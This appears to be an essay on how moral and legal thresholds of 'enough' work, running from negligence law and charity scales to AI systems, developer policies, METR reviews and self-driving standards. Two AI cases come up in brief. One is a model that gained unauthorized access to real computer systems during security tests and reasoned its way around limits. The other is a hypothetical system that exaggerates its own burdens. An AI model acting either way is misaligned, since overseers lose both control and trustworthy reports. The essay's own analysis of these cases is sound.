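Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, gave Hand's formula an economic interpretation. He and William Landes argued that Hand had only made explicit what negligence had long meant. On this view, reasonable care is the care a rational person would take if they bore both the cost of precautions and the cost of accidents, so it makes no difference who actually pays and who gets hurt. In an example from *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (Jaeger 2025), one person should not spend $500 to spare another an expected loss of $499. Hylton (2024) argues that economic theory has explained the grounds of tort law.

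Keating defends the formula but rejects Posner's interpretation, because he thinks negligence law is about what people owe one another, not what would maximize total wealth. He also points out that Hand didn't think people could use the formula to calculate an answer. In 1949, Hand wrote that nobody could estimate the injuries even approximately and that statistics on the probability of harm were never available. In 1940, he had gone further and said that deciding on due care involves a "choice between incommensurables", which the law leaves to a jury because its answer is most likely to match commonly accepted standards.

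Keating gives the example of a toy with a spinning blade that can cause serious injuries. He thinks that deciding whether a more realistic toy is worth the danger to other children takes moral judgment as well as information about costs. He adds that negligence law treats physical safety as an especially urgent interest, so we can't assume that every benefit can be traded off against injuries at some rate.

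A defender of Posner could reply that every verdict implies an exchange rate between money and safety. If a jury requires a repair costing 1,500 but not one costing 3,500, it has valued removing the risk somewhere between those amounts. That seems true, but it doesn't follow that the same rate applies to toys, haystacks and barges, or that the rate should come from what people would pay, and Posner's theory requires both claims.

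Jaeger tested how ordinary people judge such cases. Across five experiments, 1,046 participants read about accidents and were told the burden of a precaution, the probability of harm and the size of the loss. They judged defendants more harshly when the burden was less than the expected loss, as Hand's formula predicts. But even when the burden exceeded the expected loss, they judged defendants more harshly as that loss grew, and especially as harm became more probable. This effect persisted when Jaeger told participants what a cost-benefit analysis recommended.

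In the machine example, the formula excuses an owner who refuses to spend 1,500 to remove an expected loss of 1,000, and one who refuses to spend 15,000 when the chance of harm is ten times as great. Jaeger's results suggest that people would find the second refusal less reasonable. HSE's factors similarly rise from 2 for low risks to the public to 10 for high ones.

These experiments are good evidence against the claim that jurors simply apply Hand's formula without knowing it, although short written cases can't reproduce a trial and a popular judgment may be wrong. Jaeger quotes the third Restatement, which lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as "primary factors" but doesn't require jurors to multiply them.

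### Someone to draw the line

The law leaves officials a good deal of discretion over what counts as "reasonable", but it specifies who has that discretion and gives others a way to challenge how they use it. These limits count against the sceptical view, described in *Reasonableness In and Out of Negligence Law* (Zipursky, 2015), that "reasonable" is an empty term that lets officials choose whatever outcome they prefer. In the Wisconsin truck case, a jury found the truck driver 65 percent at fault and the car driver 35 percent. The truck driver objected to the judge's instructions, and two higher courts reviewed them and published their reasons. Judges explain the standard they tell juries to apply, even though juries don't usually explain their verdicts.

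Courts have applied the standard of reasonable care without fixing a number in advance. They agreed on the main considerations, decided particular cases and let later courts build on or correct the results. Moral philosophers who propose a threshold could learn from this. Weber and Chappell both leave the number open, which would look like a serious gap if a theory had to supply it in advance. The courts' approach fits Ellis's suggestion that a community may choose a figure from a justified range. It also takes the decision away from people who would benefit from a low standard. Menlove's own judgment about his haystack did not settle whether he had been careful enough, and the tug owner could not excuse itself by pointing to what other companies did.

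A good procedure doesn't guarantee a good standard, and it doesn't remove the sudden change in liability at the threshold. Under Hand's formula, an owner who refuses a repair costing 990 may have to pay 100,000 after an accident, while one who refuses a repair costing 1,010 owes nothing. Someone deciding how much to give to charity also has no court to consult, and the strangers they might have helped usually can't tell that they were victims of that person's choice, much less sue.

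The law also gives little guidance on how much people must do for others they have not endangered. Jaeger quotes the third Restatement's general rule, which imposes a duty of reasonable care on people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. English and American law generally impose no duty to rescue a stranger, so a passer-by who left the child in the pond in Singer's example would usually not be liable. If Hand's formula applied to everyone who could prevent a loss, it would require the rescue and a great deal of charity. Its success in accident cases is therefore weak evidence about how much beneficence is enough.

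Legal standards can also reflect the interests of those who help set them. The 1890 decision protected businesses from juries, and HSE decides what counts as good practice in discussions that include employers and trade associations as well as unions. Schlanger (1999), in *What Would it Mean to Have a Reasonable Woman Standard in Tort Law?*, asks whether the traditional "reasonable man" represents women fairly. Courts can also change who decides whether care was reasonable. Sugarman, in *Misusing the "No Duty" Doctrine in Tort Decisions*, argues that too many American appeal courts rule that a defendant had no duty of care when they are really deciding that the defendant was careful enough. A ruling of no duty ends the case before a jury can decide that question.

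## How the threshold changes with the agent's capability

Negligence law counts unusual skill among the circumstances that determine what care is reasonable. Some moral principles go further and require more of whoever can do more. *When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* starts from the line in the Spider-Man comics that great power must bring great responsibility. It notes that this principle alone could be incredibly demanding, so it is natural to add that the burden on the agent must not be too great. That condition protects agents only when they find it hard to help, so it would not protect an agent that finds nothing hard, as may be true of an AI system.

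### Duties that follow ability

The philosopher David Miller discusses a *capacity principle*, which assigns responsibility for helping people according to each agent's capacity to help. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), a blog post about the principle, gives the example of a child drowning near a beach, where the strongest swimmer seems to have the greatest responsibility. Miller objects that "capacity" mixes how effectively someone can help with how much helping would burden them. The strongest swimmer may be fearful, so that the rescue would distress them considerably, and if they are only slightly stronger than the next person, it isn't obvious that they should go. The blogger replies that the burden doesn't affect capacity. If one of two able rescuers is in work clothes and the other is in a swimsuit, the blogger thinks they have the same capacity and equally strong duties.

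Separating the two factors is useful because an agent can become more capable by doing more good for the same burden or the same good for a smaller one. The claim about equal duties is less convincing. *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?* gives a stronger duty to the agent who is best placed to help (the one who can do so with the least burden), which implies that the person in the swimsuit should go.

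One objection to capacity principles is that they penalize people for their ability. Suppose ten children need rescuing over a summer. The strongest swimmer would bear a burden of 2 for each rescue, and each of nine weaker swimmers would bear 3. If the duty always falls on whoever can bear it most easily, the strongest swimmer bears 20 and the others bear nothing. If each swimmer made one rescue instead, the total burden would rise to 29, but nobody would bear more than 3.

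Weber's ratio avoids this result as long as the others are willing to help. If the strongest swimmer makes a rescue that someone else would otherwise make, she improves the outcome by only 1, at a burden of 2. The ratio is 0.5, so she may leave the rescue to them. If the others refuse, a child's life depends on her and she must make the rescue. Finley (2023) describes the dispute about such cases in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*. Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people have very stringent duties to do more when others do less, while Liam Murphy, Miller and others reply that principles requiring this are unfair.

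The objection is harder to answer when ability affects how much good a person does. Suppose working on a Saturday would burden a surgeon and a clerk by 10 units each, but the surgeon would do 1,000 units of good and the clerk 40. If the required ratio of good to burden is 5, the surgeon must work and the clerk may stay at home. An effort ceiling treats them alike, since both must work if the ceiling is 10 and neither must if it is 5.

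A defender of the ratio can say that the surgeon loses her Saturday because her patients would otherwise lose far more, not as a penalty for her skill. That seems right for skills people already have. But the rule also gives students a selfish reason not to train as surgeons, and a consequentialist has to count the patients who would suffer if students acted on it. A duty to develop one's talents, which Hurka thinks is no weaker for the most talented, would forbid students to avoid training for this reason, but they would still have just as much to gain by avoiding it.

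### Singer's giving scale

Money is the easiest kind of capability to measure. The Life You Can Save, an organization that promotes the argument of Singer's book of the same name, recommends that people give a larger share as their income rises. *donation amount*, a post on a personal blog, lists the rates:

| Part of annual income | Share to give |
|---|---|
| Up to $40,000 | 0% |
| $40,000 to $81,000 | 1% |
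| $81,000 to $140,000 | 5% |
| $140,000 to $320,000 | 10% |
| $320,000 to $480,000 | 15% |
| $480,000 to $2 million | 20% |
| $2 million to $11 million | 25% |
| $11 million to $53 million | 33.3% |
| Above $53 million | 50% |

As with most income taxes, each rate applies only to the income inside its bracket. Someone who earns $100,000 would give $1,360, or about 1.4 percent, and someone who earns $1 million would give $149,360, or about 15 percent. (A forum post, *The Life You Can Save suggests people earning 40 to 80 k$/year*, describes the lowest rate as 1 percent of the whole income.)

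Singer's own principle is much stricter. He recognizes that it may put people off, so he proposes an easier public target of roughly 5 percent for the financially comfortable, less for people below that level and significantly more for the very rich. The organization's co-chief executive quotes this target in a reply to the forum post. The scale is advice about what will get people to give, so someone who follows it may still owe more on Singer's view.

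The Life You Can Save says it sets the amounts to have a barely noticeable effect on the giver's standard of living, which sounds like a ceiling on burden. But if welfare rises with the logarithm of income, giving up the same percentage reduces everyone's welfare by the same amount, so a ceiling on lost welfare would produce a flat rate. Under the rising scale, the person on $1 million loses about twelve times as much welfare as the person on $100,000.

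Under a constant ratio of good to burden, required giving would rise with income far more steeply than it does on the scale. If every dollar given does the same amount of good, all donors would have to give until they were left with the same income. So if someone with an income of $100,000 may stop when they have $40,000 left, someone with an income of $1 million would have to give away 96 percent of it before stopping.

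### A much better option

An agent can become more capable by getting better at helping, as well as by having more income. To test the rules, we add an option called powerful help to the six-option example. It is worth 1,000 at a burden of 5, the same burden as efficient help. The last column of the table uses only the original six options, with the same outcome values but every burden set to zero. We derived these results from the rules as stated earlier, and they are not claims taken from the sources.

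| Rule | Original six options | Powerful help added | Original six, no burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level of 50 | Small, wasteful and efficient help, great sacrifice | Same four and powerful help | Same four |
| Progressive rule, baseline of 40 | Small help, efficient help, great sacrifice | Small help, powerful help | Great sacrifice |
| Range rule, shortfall of a quarter | Efficient help, great sacrifice | Powerful help | Efficient help, great sacrifice |
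| Effort ceiling of 5 | Efficient help, great sacrifice | Powerful help | Great sacrifice |
| Required ratio of 5 | Efficient help, great sacrifice | Powerful help | Great sacrifice |

Powerful help improves on doing nothing by 960, 48 times as much as small help does. The fixed level still lets the agent stop at small help because 60 is above 50. The progressive rule does too, because small help is an improvement and no option does more good for as little effort.

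The other three rules require powerful help, for different reasons. Adding this option raises the range rule's threshold from 80 to 755. Powerful help also falls within the effort ceiling, so the agent must do at least as much good as it does. Moving from small help to powerful help adds 940 units of good for 3 units of burden, a ratio of about 313.

Greater ability changes what an effort ceiling requires only when the new option falls below the ceiling. With a ceiling of 2, the agent may still choose small help, even if powerful help is worth a million. The ratio rule does not have this gap, since any required ratio below 313 rules out small help here. The 80th-percentile rule gives the oddest result, because it permits both powerful help and the great sacrifice. The great sacrifice qualifies because it is at least as good as six of the seven options, although it is worth a tenth as much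 as powerful help and is four times as burdensome.

### When nothing is hard

The effort ceiling, the ratio and the progressive rule with its efficiency requirement all forbid an option if an equally easy one does more good. When no option is burdensome, all of them are equally easy, so these rules permit only the best, whatever the height of the ceiling or the size of the required ratio. In the original example, the agent must choose the great sacrifice, which no longer burdens them. If powerful help is available, they must choose that instead.

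Two of the rules approach this result gradually. If every burden falls to a quarter of its original size, the great sacrifice takes 5 units of effort, so a ceiling of 5 requires it. A required ratio of 5 requires it once burdens are seven and a half times smaller, because moving from efficient help to the great sacrifice then adds 10 units of good for 2 units of burden. The progressive rule, however, permits small help however tiny the burdens become and forbids it only when they reach zero. It's hard to see why removing the last bit of effort should make that difference.

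Even if Chappell's ceiling on effort were zero, agents would still have to choose the best option when it takes no effort. So he cannot soften the result by appealing to the fact that his ceiling falls when people become more caring and so find decent behaviour easier.

These rules let people do less than the best because people get tired, find it hard to act against their inclinations and have their own lives to live. None of these reasons would apply to an AI system that never needed willpower and had no welfare to lose, so the rules would require it to maximize. The risk of failing at difficult tasks would not exempt it, because that risk already lowers an option's expected value and the burden Chappell describes is effort of will.

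An agent without burdens would also have a separate duty to help in emergencies. In *On Satisfying Duties to Assist*, Barry and Lawford-Smith say that people who accept such a duty may extend it to catastrophic risks, at least when helping requires no significant extra sacrifice. Every emergency would meet that condition for this agent.

The fixed level and the range rule would still give the system a choice, but only because they permit gratuitous loss. Achilles at his computer, Mulgan's counterexample to such rules, is likewise an agent who could do more good without extra effort. Anyone who wants to give an AI system similar latitude has to defend Achilles's choice to do less or justify the latitude on grounds other than effort.

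### Whether an AI system can go beyond duty

If the best option is always required, nothing an AI system does can be supererogatory. *Feats without Heroes* (2016), a paper on robot ethics, comes close to this conclusion. In one of its cases, a robot is repairing a road with a jackhammer when a child runs in front of a car. A human worker who stepped in might leave a bereaved family, so we would call the rescue heroic. The robot may have no relationships or personal stake in its survival, so the paper suggests that the same act may simply be the best one. The robot could even detach a limb and use it as a tool.

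One objection to this conclusion is that spectacular rescues could lead people to expect too much of robots or defer to them too readily. The paper treats this as a secondary problem about how people respond to robots. That seems correct, since a bad effect on bystanders is one more consequence to count when deciding which act is best.

Pengelly (2023), in *The possibilities of machine morality*, argues more generally that human limits determine what people can reasonably expect of one another, so supererogation by machines, if possible at all, would need a very different justification. Pengelly also thinks that we don't understand machine agency well enough to judge whether a machine is culpable, or to blame it effectively. This creates a second problem for Chappell, who draws the line where blame becomes warranted, because we may be unable to say where that is for a machine.

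*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) leaves more room for doing extra good. It compares designs for search-and-rescue agents that a user sends to save a particular victim and that may come across other people they could save on the way. The aim is for agents to be able to take such opportunities, but not necessarily at the expense of commitments they have already accepted. An agent that rescued a second person would go beyond its assignment, but not necessarily beyond its duty. If the second rescue jeopardized nothing else, a consequentialist would probably call it required.

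*Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) offers a stronger case for latitude. It calls the agent's loss of welfare a red herring and argues that if utilitarianism is too demanding, this is because it holds people responsible for too much. That objection could still apply when helping takes no effort. A system that schedules hospital appointments might not be responsible for famine relief, even if it could easily contribute. But this limit depends on an account of what each agent is responsible for. It would determine which problems the scheduling system may ignore, but not how much good is enough on the problems it must address.

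### What could take the place of effort

Even if an AI system has no willpower to exhaust, searching for a better option uses computing time that can do more good on other tasks. Suppose another hour of searching would raise the value of the outcome by 3 units, but the same computers could do 5 units of good elsewhere. The system should stop searching, but this is only strategic satisficing, which a maximizer can accept.

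Weber mentions two other ways of understanding burdens, as the thinking needed to apply a moral theory or as lost freedom to choose among permissible options. The first makes computing time look like a burden, but the same reasoning would be less burdensome for a faster system, so its excuse would shrink as it improved. The second kind of burden could remain however fast the system became, but it would excuse an AI system only if the system's freedom to choose mattered to the system itself or to someone else.

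A more promising substitute is the burden on the people a system serves. Suppose an assistant manages a woman's savings, and the burdens in the six-option example are hers. With a required ratio of 5, she must give efficient help and may go on to the great sacrifice. The assistant should not make the great sacrifice for her without asking, because she can waive the limit that protects her but the assistant can't waive it for her. Her burdens therefore restrict how much the assistant may do as well as how much it must do.

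Damage to the machine can work in the same way. In another case from *Feats without Heroes*, a depressed owner asks a domestic robot to sit by the bed all night, although this will damage its battery. The paper suggests that the robot might count the damage only as the loss of any good that a quick replacement could not do.

An act can also put strangers at risk. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on aligning AI systems with human values, describes jumping into a treacherous sea to save someone from drowning as good but more than we can reasonably expect. It also describes a self-driving car that could swerve and slide along a tunnel wall, risking injury to its passenger and serious injury to the nearest pedestrian. Because the swimmer volunteers to take a risk while the car would impose one on other people, our reasons for excusing or praising the swimmer don't apply to the car.

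*When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?* adds two drawbacks of this kind. A rescuer may give a drowning toddler a concussion, or may prevent someone else from making a safer rescue. The paper argues that the first can help to cancel a duty and that the second weakens one. In a consequentialist theory, both already lower the value of the outcome, so they can make holding back the best option, but they don't permit an agent to do less than the best.

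The risk of error also affects which option is best. Suppose powerful help has a 90 percent chance of producing 1,000 units of good and a 10 percent chance of a disaster worth −10,000. Its expected value is −100, so doing nothing is better. But a system that misjudges the chance of disaster as only 1 percent will calculate an expected value of 890 and go ahead.

A lower threshold would not prevent this mistake, because it reduces what the system must do but still lets it take the dangerous option. A fixed level of 50 permits small help, but it also permits every option that seems better, including powerful help. To make the system cautious, someone would have to forbid certain options or require a check before the system takes them. Such limits on what the system may attempt need a different defence from a standard of good enough.

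The last possible substitute is the system's own welfare. Nobody has settled whether AI systems could be conscious or have welfare. If they could, burdens on the agent would matter again, and those burdens might be very large. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) reports the worry that artificial agents could have greater welfare needs or a higher moral status than people, which might give them a dominant claim on scarce resources.

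We can calculate how such needs would affect a threshold. Compared with doing nothing, powerful help gives others 965 units of welfare. A maximizing theory requires the system to help if its own loss is smaller than that, because helping then improves the outcome. With a required ratio of 5, the system may refuse once its loss exceeds about 161 units. If its loss falls between those two figures, it could refuse even though helping would do more good overall. If its own reports were the only evidence of the loss, it would also have a reason to exaggerate.

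## Who sets the threshold for an AI system

A standard for an AI system needs one threshold for how much good the system must do and another for how much risk of harm is acceptable. A pharmacy robot might have to deliver at least 95 percent of prescriptions on time and keep its chance of giving a patient the wrong drug below one in a million. Lowering the delivery requirement to 50 percent wouldn't make the robot safer, because it could still mix up the prescriptions it delivers.

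### A target range from the user

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe an agent whose user sets both thresholds. The user gives it a range of acceptable results, called an *aspiration*, instead of a quantity to maximize. A shopper might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. People rarely manage to write down everything they care about, so a system that maximizes one measure may do so in extreme or nonsensical ways. Using an aspiration is meant to avoid this problem.

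The agent needs a model of its environment that gives the probable results of each action. It then works as follows:

1. It estimates which expected totals it could still achieve from its current situation.
2. It chooses an action, partly at random, and sets a target range for whatever follows. It does this in such a way that the average over all the possibilities stays inside the user's range.
3. It observes what happened and repeats the process from the new situation.

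If the model is accurate and the user's range is achievable, the expected total will fall within that range.

The guarantee covers only the average. Suppose a user in the six-option example asks this agent for an outcome value between 65 and 75. Wasteful help, valued at 70, would meet this request, but the agent may also combine efficient help, valued at 90, with a chance of something worse. Giving efficient help 70 percent of the time and doing nothing otherwise has an expected value of 75. So does giving efficient help about 79 percent of the time and interfering otherwise, which means doing harm in about a fifth of cases.

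Dima and colleagues suggest extra criteria that could prevent this. Designers can make the agent prefer actions that reduce the variation in results, that resemble what people usually do, or that keep it out of situations where a malfunction could cause chaos. They advise against maximizing these criteria too, since that could bring back the original problem.

The upper limit of the range is harder to defend morally. It stops the agent from simply giving efficient help, even when that would be no more burdensome than wasteful help, so it builds in a gratuitous loss. The best defence is that the measured value may differ from the true value, and is most likely to do so at very high scores. A user who trusts the measure can leave the range without an upper limit. The agent then starts out as an ordinary satisficer, although the algorithm may narrow its range later.

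The method also lets the user set thresholds as probabilities, requiring each wanted event to have a probability of at least α and each unwanted event a probability of at most β. For the pharmacy robot, α is 0.95 and β is 0.000001. If no plan meets both, someone has to decide whether to accept later deliveries or more mistakes.

Users are well placed to choose α, because they know what they want and often bear the burden of getting it. But they can still choose badly, for example by setting it too high. The program that Shinriki and colleagues tested never settled on an option when its target was out of reach. It multiplies each option's share of past trials by its surplus or shortfall against the target, so repeating an option makes it look better if it exceeds the target and worse if it falls short.

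Users are much less suitable judges of β when the risk falls on other people. A passenger late for a flight might accept a risk to pedestrians that the pedestrians would not.

A threshold can also reduce performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers satisficers and *quantilizers*, which choose at random among the options with the highest expected value. It suggests that neither is likely to add enough safety to justify the lost performance, because both restrict an agent's planning everywhere, even where there is no danger. A range that the user sets for each task could reduce performance less, since it can be wide where mistakes are harmless. But users competing with one another would still be tempted to set no upper limit.

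### The developer's standard

The developer makes many of the choices about an AI system's threshold before anyone uses the system. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses the document in training.

The document gives no figure for how much help is enough. It rejects doing little as a safe default, treating the risk of being too cautious as just as real as the risk of being harmful. If Claude helps with all or part of a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. Claude may decline without giving reasons, but it must not hand over deliberately poor work and imply that this is the best it can do.

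This is close to a ban on gratuitous loss, but it applies only to the task at hand. Someone who asks Claude to fix a bug probably wants to hear about other bugs, but Claude does not have to fix them. The request limits what Claude is responsible for, and the standard within that limit is high. A maximizing consequentialist would object that the most valuable use of Claude may be something its users never request, and the document does not require Claude to look for it.

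Askell and colleagues propose judging risk by imagining that 1,000 people have sent the same message. Because the model answers so many people, each answer works more like a policy than a single choice. Some tasks are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm others. Other tasks are acceptable even if most senders are malicious, because they could do little damage or the other senders would benefit greatly. The acceptable share of malicious users therefore depends on the possible harm and benefit. If an answer gives each honest user a benefit of 1 and lets each malicious user do damage of 10,000, the benefit and the damage balance when about one user in 10,000 is malicious.

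The document also gives human oversight priority over the model's own ethical judgment for now. Training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without anyone noticing, and people need to be able to stop and correct it. The model may still refuse to take part in something it considers wrong. But it should not undermine a legitimate attempt to stop it, even if it is confident in its own reasoning.

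Developers have good reasons to claim this authority. They know how they trained the system, and they see patterns across many conversations that no single user could. But they also earn money when people use it. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, and they include legal, financial and reputational harm to the company among the harms the model should consider. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

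Developers can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of new biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold isn't suspicious in itself, since the first version may have been a poor guess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a more serious complaint, which Nathan Calvin, who scrutinizes AI companies, raised with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin objected that the company had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He argues more broadly that a responsible company can raise standards across the industry, and that it has far more influence at the frontier than behind it.

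That argument may be correct, but it makes the threshold depend on what competitors do, and a threshold that a company would abandon under competitive pressure does little to limit risk.

### Outsiders who check the developer

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that claim for METR, which evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

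A low risk rating for one model is weak evidence of how risky the next will be. If the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, that reason weakens with every improvement in ability. Better safeguards could keep the risk low for longer.

The terms of the review also matter. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In October, Anthropic gave a six-person METR team nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have, and gave up any veto over publication of the team's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

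More access led to a more pointed disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disputes whether the early warning should have been triggered, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Both positions can be true, because an early warning should come before the danger does.

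Readers can't easily judge for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could say when a removal affected its findings and state its main conclusions freely. METR also admits that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

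In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that the arrangement can't work because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has granted. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR could not check Anthropic the way a government regulator can check a bank.

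The charge about independence seems overstated, because METR was willing to contradict its host on an important point in the November review. The charge about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator can report that a company has probably crossed its own threshold, but it can't make the company stop and didn't choose the threshold.

### The careful and competent driver

Governments have gone furthest in setting thresholds for self-driving vehicles. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry concluded that the state should license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, a condition the commission called a positive balance of risks. Once a system meets that condition, the commission held, unavoidable remaining risk is no reason to keep it off the road.

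Britain adopted a stricter comparison. Its Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, as CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* notes. Ministers must write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The second aim resembles a progressive baseline. The first is a higher standard than beating the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted.

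Suppose human drivers as a whole cause 100 serious injuries per billion miles, and careful and competent ones cause 60. A vehicle that causes 80 has a positive balance of risks but fails the first British aim.

Rejecting that vehicle also does harm. If it would have replaced a billion miles of ordinary driving a year, each year of delay means 20 more injuries. A stricter standard might lead to a vehicle that causes only 50 injuries over the same distance but arrives two years later. The delay would result in 40 more injuries. The better vehicle would then prevent 30 more injuries a year than the first would have, so it would make up for the delay in 16 months. If the first vehicle would have improved just as quickly after its release, the stricter standard would never make up for the delay.

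People disagreed about this from the start. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, consulted on three standards:

- As safe as a competent and careful driver.
- As safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault.
- Safer than the average driver overall.

Everyone who responded wanted vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The commissions therefore recommended that a minister publish the standard. When the UK government later proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard, 56 percent of respondents were in favour and 39 percent against. The government's *Self-driving vehicle safety ambition consultation* records its decision to keep that standard and write it into the bill.

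The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a draft of the principles published in June, sets the standard at this level, although the Act would allow a higher one. The government argues that nobody has defined a measurable one. It also worries that a higher standard would depart from the planned international rules and delay the safety benefits. The draft's ten principles describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and being considerate around pedestrians and cyclists.

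It contains no numerical target, mainly because there is too little evidence to check whether a vehicle meets one before it goes on sale. If careful drivers cause one serious crash every 10 million miles, a new fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without causing one before we could be 95 percent confident that it was safer. British trials are far too small for that. Crash figures also arrive late and vary with the type of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording them.

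One principle is that vehicles should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group. A fleet that prevented 100 deaths among passengers but caused 20 more among cyclists would violate this principle, although a rule based only on total outcome value would allow it because fewer people would die overall.

The standard's main weakness is that it uses human ability as the benchmark. The draft cites research by Waymo, the US driverless taxi operator, showing 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. If machines can do that well, matching a careful person may soon seem too easy a requirement. Some respondents already called the standard unambitious, given what the vehicles can do.

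A public authority answers to the people at risk, including those who will never buy the product, and it can hold every company to the same standard. But it depends on companies for data, and it has its own interest in attracting new industries. The method also works better for driving than for a general-purpose AI system, because societies have licensed human drivers for a century and no comparable examination covers everything such a system might do.

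### What frontier AI laws leave to developers

Laws on the most capable general-purpose models mostly require developers to have thresholds without specifying what they should be. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, but it leaves developers to decide how likely a catastrophe may become.

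New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, divides the work in much the same way. The legislature's 2025 version would have gone further by forbidding the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard that courts and officials could have applied themselves. The amended law relies instead on published frameworks and incident reports.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, also lets developers set the figures, but companies that sign it must define tiers of risk, explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and not proceed if it isn't. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and the European Commission can question a company's reasoning.

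This division makes sense while nobody knows how to measure the risks well, because a figure in a statute could soon be obsolete. But it also gives developers a reason to promise little, since modest commitments are easier to meet. Calvin made a related charge, that Anthropic had written a separate and weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended this too as a matter of flexibility. Developers also help write the laws. According to Amodei, Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

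Courts could set a standard independently of developers. A judge can find that a whole industry has been careless, as in the case of the tugs that had no working radios. But courts usually act after someone has been hurt, and damages are a poor remedy for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or kills the victims.

The public can take part earlier. In six workshops for the UK government's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), researchers gave people time to learn about the driving standard and discuss it. Participants moderately supported the standard, and their support grew when they understood that "careful and competent" meant better than average. Many found the phrase ambiguous, and participants described good driving more readily through behaviour than through statistics. One suggestion, which others liked, was to use the advanced driving test as the benchmark.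 Discussions like these can show which risks people will accept and why, but not whether a particular vehicle meets the standard.

### When the line should move

Wider use can be as strong a reason to review a threshold as greater capability. If the threshold allows a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm per task, a system that performs a million tasks a year at that limit can be expected to cause about one serious harm a year. At a billion tasks, the expected number rises to about a thousand. To keep the total steady, whoever sets the threshold would have to make the limit for each task a thousand times stricter.

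Other triggers for a review are an incident that the safety case did not predict, a new way for the system to cause harm, and evidence that a better result has become easy to achieve. British ministers must publish a yearly report on how self-driving vehicles perform, which at least creates a regular occasion to ask whether the standard is still right. Askell and colleagues call their document a "perpetual work in progress", but that lets the company decide when to revise it. A developer could make a stronger commitment by naming in advance the test results that would force a review and letting an outsider decide whether they had occurred.

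The system should not be able to relax either threshold. If it could, an agent that found it difficult to reach 60 could always succeed by deciding that 40 is enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies two problems with the conduct of the company's models after they gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and they engaged in motivated reasoning, the fault that would lead a system to conclude that a limit did not apply to it.

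The agent that Dima and colleagues describe can adapt without changing the user's target range. It revises its intermediate targets as events unfold, but only in ways that keep the expected total within that range. Simon's house seller, by contrast, may lower the asking price, which is the threshold itself.

Sometimes a system will correctly identify its threshold as a mistake. A delivery robot required to make 95 percent of its deliveries on time may find that no route allows it. The robot should then report the problem, with its evidence, and let a person decide. This takes time, and that person may have less information than the system. The delay seems worth accepting as long as people can't reliably tell a sound argument for a lower threshold from one that only makes the system's task easier.

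Making a limit stricter is less dangerous than loosening it, and Askell and colleagues tell Claude to be less wary of unverified instructions that ask for more caution than of those that ask for less. But a system that adopts a stricter limit may stop doing work that people depend on. It should tell them about the change, for the same reason that it should not pass off poor work as its best.
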